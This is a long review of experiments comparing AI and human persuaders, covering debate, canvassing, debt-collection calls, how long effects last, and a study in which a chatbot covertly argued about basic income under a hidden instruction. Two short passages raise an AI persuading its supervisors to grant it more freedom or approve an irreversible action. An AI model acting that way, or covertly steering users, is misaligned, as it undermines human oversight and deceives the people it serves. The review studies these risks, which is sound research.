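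Liu and colleagues showed that Claude could be more persuasive than motivated amateurs in a quiz, but left open how it would compare with professional persuaders. The human persuaders were crowd workers, and a bonus could make them try harder without making them skilled or well informed. The researchers also banned participants from searching the web, so the humans had to argue about trivia from memory. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. In an exploratory analysis, Claude's heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" accounted for part of its advantage, and the evidence that length mattered was weaker.

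### Debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders in the expert-persuader study introduced at the start of this report. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders. They randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation in which an AI discussed a neutral, non-political topic. They did not tell listeners whether their partner was human.

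The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles or raising the state pension age. Listeners rated a proposal before and after a typed conversation of 2 to 10 turns. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all had instructions to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points on a 0–100 scale |
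|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited from an online survey platform | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who chose their issues, did research and practised beforehand | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

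The experts had good financial reasons to try, since the canvassers earned £140 an hour and the expert persuaders could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI still won, but facing better opponents nearly halved its lead, from 8.2 points to 4.6.

The canvassers and debaters took part in separate experiments with different sets of AI models, so the canvassers' larger deficit against the AI does not show that they were worse persuaders. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control conversation. The AI moved it 5.9 points more, or about 12.8 points in total, so the canvassers achieved a little over half the AI's effect.

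The neutral chat shows that the canvassers persuaded people. Without it, the AI's lead of 5.9 points could have meant that the AI moved opinion by 6 points and the canvassers barely moved it. Subtracting the neutral chat's result from both the AI's and the canvassers' results doesn't change the lead.

Between 4% and 5% of listeners in these three experiments left before giving their final rating. In the first two, fewer people left the AI and control groups than left the groups with human persuaders, which could have distorted the comparison. The AI still led when the researchers recalculated its lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left.

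The debaters each practiced in only about five conversations with real listeners, roughly an hour and a half in total, and received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. This was probably enough to learn the chat software, but perhaps not to adapt their spoken debate skills to a typed conversation with a stranger.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coaching did not significantly improve their performance.

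The researchers also restricted some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' typical pace, about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models did not reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 after 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Meeting that target for the remaining 60% would bring its overall average to 51.

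Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied. The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can write in the time available. The limits cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by only 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them.

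Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. In an analysis that adjusted for the number of claims and excluded the slowed-down AI, humans moved opinion only 0.9 points less than the AI did, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more.

This is good evidence that quantity matters, but, as in the study of 707 political issues, it does not show that facts alone persuaded people. A shorter message also leaves less room for examples, explanations and answers to objections. The researchers made messages shorter and replies slower at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

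### What "more than three times" meant in donations

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to raising money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The control group again chatted about a neutral topic.

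According to the abstract, the AI was "more than 3x more effective" than the canvassers. In the latest version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control group that had a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about 3.2 times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence per person.

The ratio is also much less certain than it sounds. An earlier version of the paper gave the effects as 17.2 and 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7. The interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, and if the true effect were close to zero, the ratio would be enormous. The difference between the two effects in that version was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, which is enough to support the claim that the AI raised more money.

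The sums raised in the experiment were tiny compared with what the canvassers normally raised. The AppcoUK team had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor. At £140 an hour for a canvasser, a typical ten-minute conversation in the experiment cost about £23 and brought in less than 7p extra. The experiment tested who was better at getting people to give away part of a small, unexpected bonus. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account may take different skills.

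The explanation based on quantity of information is weaker for donations than for opinions. The donation experiment did not test a slowed-down AI. The researchers told Claude only to provide concrete facts about what donations achieve, but listeners also rated it higher than the canvassers on six other persuasive techniques. The largest gap, 15.0 points, was for helping people make a specific plan to give, compared with 10.3 points for providing facts.

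The petition experiments also give little reason to assume that more facts produce more action. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how much people felt they had learned and how far their attitudes changed, but the correlation between learning and signing the petition was −0.16 and not significant.

### Whether speed is a fair advantage

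Slowing the AI down helps explain its lead over human persuaders, but the lead is still real. Typed conversation is a normal setting for persuasion, since political campaigns send text messages, companies answer customers through chat windows, and people argue about politics on social media. An AI may persuade better in these settings because it can produce a well-supported answer in seconds, and someone who uses it to influence people has no reason to slow it down.

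The objection is that speed matters unusually much in the medium the experiment used. A debater who produces 51 words every 92 seconds averages about 33 words a minute. People commonly speak at around 150 words a minute, so the same debater could say about 230 words in those 92 seconds. The AI would gain much less from switching to speech, because listeners could not follow it if it talked several times faster than a person. It might still choose better facts, but it would lose much of its advantage in quantity.

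Some of the experiment's rules made typing even harder. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. For example, a campaign worker who texts all day might have a file of tested replies to common objections.

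Prepared text could make canvassers much more persuasive. The short AI-written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 707 political issues moved opinion about as much as the canvassers did in a whole conversation. The two studies covered different issues and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a canvasser who could paste in good material and then respond personally might close much of the gap. That would be a more demanding comparison than a canvasser who types every word, especially for judging what AI adds to an organised campaign.

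The topics may have favoured the AI too. The debaters could choose their issues, but only from policy questions such as the state pension age. Facts about costs and consequences are relevant to that question, and few people know many of them. Such facts may matter less when someone is deciding whether to trust a salesperson or join a religious movement.

Both arguments are sound. The experiments show that AI can out-persuade skilled strangers in typed conversations about policy, but the broader claim that AI is generally more persuasive than people needs evidence from other settings.

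### Voice calls, face-to-face contact and existing relationships

The best evidence from voice calls favors human persuaders, though it comes from older technology. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to persuade people to repay overdue loans. The company generally left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and passed larger ones to human callers within six days. Borrowers just above and just below this limit should be similar, so the researchers could compare their repayments. About a month after the due date, borrowers left to the AI had repaid 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than those passed to human callers.

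The company also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts, in which either an AI or a human made the calls for the first five days. By the fifth day, the AI was 12 percentage points behind. Humans called more often, which could explain some of this gap, so Choi and colleagues also compared only the first calls that borrowers answered. With an AI caller, the share of borrowers who promised to repay was 21 points lower, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower.

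The AI callers improved most between August and October 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and a current model would probably understand borrowers better and answer them more naturally. But borrowers who made a promise to the AI were less likely to keep it than those who made one to a person, and better technology may not remove this disadvantage. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel no moral duty to a machine and may find it less unpleasant to let one down, which would give human callers an advantage that does not depend on what they say.

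Newer voice systems have had mixed results, and the tests are less informative. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a sales agent built from recordings of human calls. In blind tests on 22 criteria, it came close to human performance on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuasion and handling objections. For *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers had lifelike AI agents telephone 4,300 people to try to change their political views. They found no overall difference in persuasiveness between male and female voices. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better.

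Listeners may also respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as effectively as proficient human staff. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, its success rate fell by 80%. Disclosure seems to matter less in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling political messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Listeners in their own study were given no such label, so the AI's lead applies to conversations in which people had to guess whether they were talking to a machine.

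The evidence on face-to-face contact is indirect. Human persuaders might benefit from eye contact, warmth or their standing in a community. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and an experiment in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening added nothing to the effect of a video conversation. These studies weaken the assumption that human presence must be a great advantage, but they did not test in-person conversation, and they compared forms of human communication with each other rather than with AI.

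The largest gap in the evidence is probably the lack of persuaders who already know their listeners. All the expert persuaders were strangers, while much real influence comes from friends, relatives, doctors and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on friends who text each other to encourage voting, and accept that relationships can make messages unusually effective. Choi and colleagues mention a debt-collection experiment in which text messages improved repayment only if they named a bank manager who had previously served the customer. Speed and length could not explain the benefit of a familiar name in such a short text.

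### Equal, better and cheaper

Saying that AI rivals human persuaders could mean that AI persuades as well as an ordinary person in a conversation, that it persuades better than the best people, or that it costs less per conversation. Each claim needs different evidence and matters for different risks.

| Claim | State of the evidence | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| AI equals ordinary people | Strong for typed chat with strangers, weaker for voice | Fraud and propaganda on a large scale |
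| AI beats the best people | Good for typed policy discussions, largely untested elsewhere | Persuaders who can already hire experts |
| AI is cheaper per conversation | Likely for text, but dependent on the task and on the cost of reaching people | Groups that cannot afford human staff |

The claim that AI persuades as well as ordinary people is the least dramatic, but that level of persuasiveness may be enough to cause serious harm. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as an average accomplice, but can talk to thousands of people at once, removes a fraudster's need to recruit accomplices. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no consistent difference between AI and humans, which would ease concerns about superhuman persuasion much more than concerns about fraud.

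Whether AI is more persuasive than experts matters most to people who already have access to experts. A rich political party can hire professional canvassers, and an intelligence service can train officers to win over one important official. An AI that is only as persuasive as an ordinary person would add little to what they can achieve in a single conversation. A lead of 5 or 6 points over professional canvassers, however, could be valuable in a campaign. The result is less informative about winning over an official, because the experiments tested short typed exchanges with strangers, while an officer might spend months building trust in person.

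Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. In debt collection, however, Choi and colleagues found that after accounting for salaries, AI was less cost-effective than human callers except on smaller debts, where it matched them. They left out the costs of developing the AI and of recruiting and training human staff, so a full comparison could favor either.

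One worry is that an AI might pursue its own aims and persuade the people supervising it to give it more freedom. The relevant comparison is then with what the supervisors would have decided if the AI had not tried to persuade them. None of the three claims is central to this worry. No human would otherwise be trying to persuade the supervisors, so it hardly matters whether the AI is better or cheaper than a human persuader.

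## How long the effects last

Most of the effects described so far come from questions that people answered within minutes of a conversation. A campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to survive until November, so some researchers contact participants again weeks later and compare the groups a second time. The usual summary is the persistence ratio:

persistence ratio = effect at follow-up / effect measured immediately

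Suppose the bus researchers question everyone again after a month and find that the people who discussed buses are 1.6 points above the gardeners, down from 4. Then 40% of the effect is left (1.6 / 4 = 0.4).

### Weaknesses of the persistence ratio

The ratio of the later effect to the first is uncertain because both estimates are noisy. The bus effect of 4 points had a margin of error of 2.2 points. If all 2,000 residents return, the later effect has about the same margin, and its interval runs from −0.6 to 3.8 points. Even if the researchers knew that the first effect was exactly 4 points, the ratio could lie anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.95. An experiment can therefore detect persuasion but still need far more participants to show whether it lasts.

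For a ratio R, an approximate standard error is

R × √[(s₁ / E₁)² + (s₀ / E₀)²]

where E₀ and E₁ are the immediate and later effects, and s₀ and s₁ are their standard errors. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The formula treats the errors in the two effects as independent. In practice the same people usually answer both times, which tends to make the true uncertainty a little smaller.

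The ratio also depends on who answers the second survey. If residents whom the chatbot irritated skip it, the effect will seem to last longer than it did. Similar return rates in the two groups are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Researchers can at least calculate both effects using only the people who answered both surveys.

Politeness can instead make the ratio too low. If 1 of the original 4 points came from a wish to please the researchers, and that wish had gone by the second survey, genuine persuasion fell only from 3 points to 1.6. That means 53% of it remained, not 40%.

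### Political opinions after a month

The study of 707 political issues included a one-month follow-up for GPT-4o, in which Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who answered both the original survey and the follow-up. The first experiment had two rounds of conversations, and the second round covered a wider range of issues. The last column of the table below uses the formula above.

| Treatment | Effect at once, in points | Effect after a month, in points | Share left | Approximate 95% interval |
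|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% | 24% to 48% |
| Conversation, second round | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% | 32% to 52% |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% | 23% to 76% |

Hackenburg and colleagues present the 36% and 42% as evidence of durable attitude change. This is fair, since an effect of 3 or 4 points a month after one chat is well above zero, but more than half of the original effect had faded by then.

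The row for the message shows that the conversation's advantage over a short text shrank over time. Immediately afterwards, the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. After a month, the effects were 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation, and the decline in the conversation's advantage was statistically significant. The remaining gap has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so the conversation may still have had some advantage. But a campaign planning a month ahead has much less reason to prefer a nine-minute conversation to a message that takes a minute to read.

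These ratios come from one version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues did not follow up the later experiments, which included the more persuasive models. They estimated an average effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. If 36% to 42% of that remained after a month, the effect would be about 6 or 7 points, but stronger effects may not fade at the same rate as weaker ones.

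In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, roughly 34% of the effect remained after 41 days, according to a referee's report in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. This is close to the ratio for GPT-4o, but the amounts differ, since a third of 2.9 points is only about 1 point on the 100-point scale. The phrase "weaker but still evident", which Science News used in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, would fit both this result and a far more durable one.

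*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that the follow-up counters the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The follow-up does show that the shifts partly lasted, but a lasting shift of 1 point would matter only in a close election. Lin and colleagues' supplement lists follow-up methods only for the US experiment, so the ratio may not apply to the effects of about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

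The same referee noted that the researchers had reported no difference in drop-out between the groups, but still asked for a diagram showing how many people left and how many came back. The request was reasonable because a ratio based on 90% of the original sample is more trustworthy than the same ratio based on 40%, even if both groups shrink equally.

### A disguised follow-up

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried harder than most researchers to keep participants from guessing the purpose of the second survey. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. The others talked for up to six minutes with GPT-4o, which either tried to move them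 towards the midpoint or discussed the subject without trying to change their view.

Of those who talked with the persuasive version, 32.8% moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9.1% of the control group. In the abstract, Walter describes a reduction in polarisation of 20 percentage points. The persuasive group's average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 scale steps more than the control group's. The supposedly neutral chatbot had instructions to strengthen people's confidence in their existing opinion, which may have widened the gap slightly, though 84% of its users did not change their answer.

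Walter later invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated study, with a different researcher account, a new design and extra questions on other subjects. After an average of 29 days, 70.1% of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Politeness is unlikely to explain this, because people who did not connect the two surveys had no reason to repeat an answer they thought the first researcher wanted.

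Significance alone does not show how much of the effect remained. If the answers varied as much as before, an effect of about 0.16 steps, or 41% of the original, would have passed the usual significance test in the smaller sample.

Walter also checked whether the people who returned had been unusually easy to persuade. The immediate effect among them was nearly the same as in the full sample. This rules out that bias, but it doesn't show whether the people who didn't return kept their new opinions for as long.

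### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known claim that the effects last is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Its participants were 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the September 11 attacks. They described the theory in their own words, explained what evidence convinced them, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.

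GPT-4 Turbo responded to the evidence each person gave for their belief over three rounds of conversation, while the control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64. The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true, so the effect did not depend on inventing evidence.

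A persistence ratio near 1 is much higher than the 36% to 42% for political issues, possibly because the conversations that produced it dealt with specific factual claims. Once someone has learned why a piece of evidence is wrong, they have less reason to hold the belief it supported. An opinion on taxes or immigration depends on many considerations, and a news story can remind people of the ones behind their earlier opinion. The studies also differed in their participants, questions and models, which could explain some or all of the gap.

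Later trials have replicated the immediate effect. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is a human. The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings extended the method to conspiracy theories that were only days old. None of these results by itself confirms the two-month finding, because that would require measuring beliefs again after a similar delay.

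### What two measurements leave open

Most of these studies measured the effect twice, and two measurements cannot show how it will develop. Suppose 40% is left after 30 days. The effect may be decaying exponentially, which means that it loses the same fraction of what remains every day:

share left after t days = e^(−kt)

If the share of the effect left after t days is e^(−kt), then a share of 0.4 at 30 days gives k = −ln(0.4) / 30 = 0.0305 per day. The half-life is ln(2) / k, or about 23 days, and the share left after 90 days is 0.4³, or about 6%.

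The effect may instead have dropped quickly to 40% and stayed there. A third possibility is a power curve, which falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as memory often does. The version used below is (1 + t)^(−0.27).

| Days after the conversation | Exponential decay | Power curve | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90 | 6% | 30% | 40% |
| 365 | almost 0% | 20% | 40% |

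All three curves match the same two measurements. If the initial effect were as large as GPT-4o's 9 points, a follow-up at 90 days could distinguish exponential decay from the other two, because the predicted effect would be 0.6 points under exponential decay and about 3 points under the others. If the initial effect were 3 points, the predictions would differ by only about 1 point, so the researchers would need a much larger sample.

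### One effect measured seven times

A pilot test by Velez and colleagues shows how much an additional follow-up can change a study's conclusions. In July 2026, before their main experiment on covert persuasion, they randomly assigned 4,423 users of their chatbot to one of two hidden instructions, which directed the model either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject, then measured their views with five questions.

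Velez and colleagues report in their main text that the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, so 60% of it remained. Their appendix gives the full series but standardises the effect slightly differently, so the first figure there is 0.173.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Effect, in standard deviations | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.101 | 58% |
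| 5 | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 35% |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 16% |

A researcher who stopped measuring after three weeks could report that most of the effect had lasted, while one who measured only at the end would have found no significant effect. The apparent recovery in week 7 is probably noise, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. Exponential decay through the first two measurements predicts 0.034 after nine weeks, close to the observed 0.027. A plateau at 0.06 from the fifth week onwards also fits every later result to within one standard error, so even seven measurements are not enough to determine the shape of the curve.

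Between 52% and 66% of the original participants answered each survey, and response rates were almost the same across groups. The pilot was not preregistered, and its first measurement came while the instructions were still active, so some people may have discussed social media again after it.

The results for individual questions are consistent with the idea that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in general judgements. Eight weeks later, people who had heard the favourable case were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The smaller effect on their views about whether social media does more good than harm had disappeared. With five questions and seven surveys, though, a pattern like this could easily arise by chance.

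### Canvassers and television advertisements

Human persuasion can be more or less durable than this. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to voters' homes in Miami. About 500 voters answered the door and talked for around ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. The conversations about prejudice reduced it, and the reduction was still present three months later. They also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen opposing arguments.

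The canvassers used a method now called deep canvassing: they asked voters about times they had been judged, and listened without criticising them. Hackenburg and colleagues told language models to use a version of this strategy, and it had a smaller immediate effect on opinions than simply telling the models to be persuasive. Selecting strategies by immediate effect would therefore have ruled it out, even though a strategy that starts weaker could be ahead after three months.

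The effects of political advertising can fade much faster. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign for *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* The campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements, and the researchers randomly varied when the television ads started and how many ran in each area. Daily telephone polls showed a strong effect on voting preferences that had largely vanished within about a week.

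*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) found a similar pattern in 49 field experiments. When campaigns contacted people long before election day, researchers who measured preferences immediately afterward sometimes found a change, but it faded before the vote.

The effects of AI conversations about politics therefore seem to last longer than those of the Texas advertisements but not as long as those of the Miami canvassing. This ranking is rough, because the studies covered different subjects and the advertisements reached people who had not agreed to discuss anything. The effects of human persuasion lasted from about a week to at least three months, so the subject and the kind of message probably matter at least as much as whether the persuader is a machine.

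### Opposing messages, repetition and delayed effects

After an AI experiment, participants may or may not hear the other side. In an election they will, often from a rival campaign with its own chatbot. A follow-up survey measures the effect that remains after whatever opposing messages participants happened to encounter, but not how well the effect would survive a deliberate reply. Researchers could test this as Broockman and Kalla did, by showing the opposing case to both the treatment and control groups during a follow-up survey and then comparing the groups again.

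Repetition could make up for decay. With a half-life of 23 days, about 81% of an effect is left after a week. If a resident talked to the bus chatbot every week and each conversation added another 4 points, the total would level off at 4 / (1 − 0.81), or about 21 points. That is almost certainly too high, since the chatbot would run out of new arguments and the resident might lose patience. But the calculation shows that a fading effect can still produce a large, lasting change if the conversations continue.

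The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of repeated exposure, and it found that the effect did not build up. Weekly estimates of the covert effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, and none was significant. But many participants encountered few or no arguments, so the result is weak evidence about people who encounter an argument every week.

The covert effect may have faded within days. In a further analysis, it was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation offering an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days, and 0.034 overall. The researchers warn against reading this causally, because participants' own behaviour determined their group. People who often discuss money or work may be easier to persuade on a basic income.

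Some effects may also grow. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive as people forget that they distrusted its source. This could happen with arguments from an AI. Actions can also have delayed consequences. If a seven-minute chat leads someone to sign a petition and join its mailing list, the organisation could keep sending them persuasive messages for months. A single follow-up on the original question would miss most of this.

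### When durability matters for harm

Persuasion can cause some harms even if its effect is brief. A fraudster who persuades someone to transfer their savings or hand over a password has succeeded once they do it, even if the victim regrets it an hour later. Similarly, an AI that persuades a supervisor to approve one irreversible action would not need the supervisor to still agree the next day.

The effect of a conversation on an election depends on how soon afterwards people vote. If the effect in the US election experiment decayed exponentially, with 34% left after 41 days, its half-life would be about 26 days. A conversation on the eve of the vote would keep nearly all its effect, while one six weeks earlier would keep about a third. A campaign can therefore schedule conversations close to the vote. People who vote by post straight after a conversation can't change their vote when the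 effect fades.

How long an effect lasts matters much more when harm builds up through repeated decisions or a lasting belief. Someone who stops taking a long-term medicine because of a chatbot's false claim is in less danger if they believe it for a day than for a year. A company that wanted to shift public opinion on a policy over several years would need effects that lasted, or regular chances to renew them.

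Beneficial uses often need longer-lasting effects than harmful ones. Walter suggests that public institutions could use chatbots to reduce polarisation, but this would achieve little if people returned to their old positions within a few weeks.

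## From an assigned conversation to everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to have a persuasive conversation. They measure a chatbot's influence on someone who is already talking to it, but not how many people would have started talking without the payment. The effect on a whole population depends on both:

population effect = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

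Suppose the city texts all its residents a link to the bus chatbot and 2% of them use it. If the chatbot raises their support by 4 points, average support in the city rises by 0.02 × 4, or 0.08 points. The calculation assumes that the chatbot has no effect on the other 98%. It also assumes that the 2% are as easy to persuade as the people in the experiment, which is doubtful if most of them already liked free buses.

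An intent-to-treat effect is an average over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. The 2.4-point rise in turnout from canvassing in New Haven is an example. Dividing it by 27%, the share of households that canvassers reached, gives an effect of about 9 points on the people they reached. The 9-point figure is a better measure of how well a doorstep conversation works, but a campaign deciding whether to canvass a city needs the 2.4-point figure.

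### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues measured reach as well as persuasion. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a custom-built chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks.

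- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Everyone could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

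The researchers expected the argument to reach nearly everyone in the covert group. After five weeks it had reached only a third. For every user in all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention of basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

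| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

### The effect on people who encountered the argument

The covert figures are intent-to-treat effects, so they average over everyone assigned, including the 40% who never encountered the subject. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the overt conversation's effect.

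Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. They counted only people who had a conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. This figure is lower than 60% partly because some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. When the chatbot was told to oppose basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first.

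Low reach therefore explains only a small part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion. If everyone in the 60% had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22. The actual effect was less than a sixth of that. According to the abstract, the risk of overstatement arises because chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion, but a brief covert mention was also much less persuasive than a full conversation. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation.

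A reader could instead define "reached" as having a sustained conversation about basic income. The covert group's reach would then be far below 60%, and the effect on those reached might be much larger. Either definition works in the formula, as long as it is used for both the share reached and the effect.

Timing and politeness may also have widened the gap. People answered immediately after the overt conversation, but some had last encountered a covert argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who encountered the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. This group was not random, however. People were also far more likely to notice that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, which made it easier to guess what answer the researchers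 wanted, and some may have given it to be polite.

The researchers also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This is limited evidence against a link, because the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in the effect with each standard deviation of additional predicted exposure runs from a fall of 0.045 to a rise of 0.038. A rise of 0.038 would more than double the average effect of 0.034.

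### Objections and the researchers' replies

On a two-sided reading, the covert effect might be zero or twice the estimate. But even 0.069 standard deviations, the top of the interval, would imply an effect of only about 0.12 on the 60% who encountered the subject, a third of the overt effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that covert mentions persuade less than a full conversation, but much weaker evidence that they are harmless, because a shift of 3.7 points in a vote would decide many elections.

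One objection is that the researchers held the chatbot back. They limited how often it raised the subject and used a second model to delete closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. A company less worried about being caught could push harder.

Velez and colleagues reply that users would notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people using the ordinary version did. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The researchers also scored replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

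The reply is plausible, but the experiment cannot show that users would leave. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others, which is weak evidence of their loyalty because the researchers were paying them to use the chatbot. The reward model's scores are also only predictions of people's preferences.

The small effect is unlikely to be due to the models being unpersuasive. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, in overt conversations with a separate sample. A single conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

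The choice of a single, little-discussed issue is harder to assess. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. Such questions made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, and economic problems another 1.8%, while immigration accounted for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%. A chatbot would have had far fewer natural openings to argue about abortion, and people's opinions on it would probably have been harder to change.

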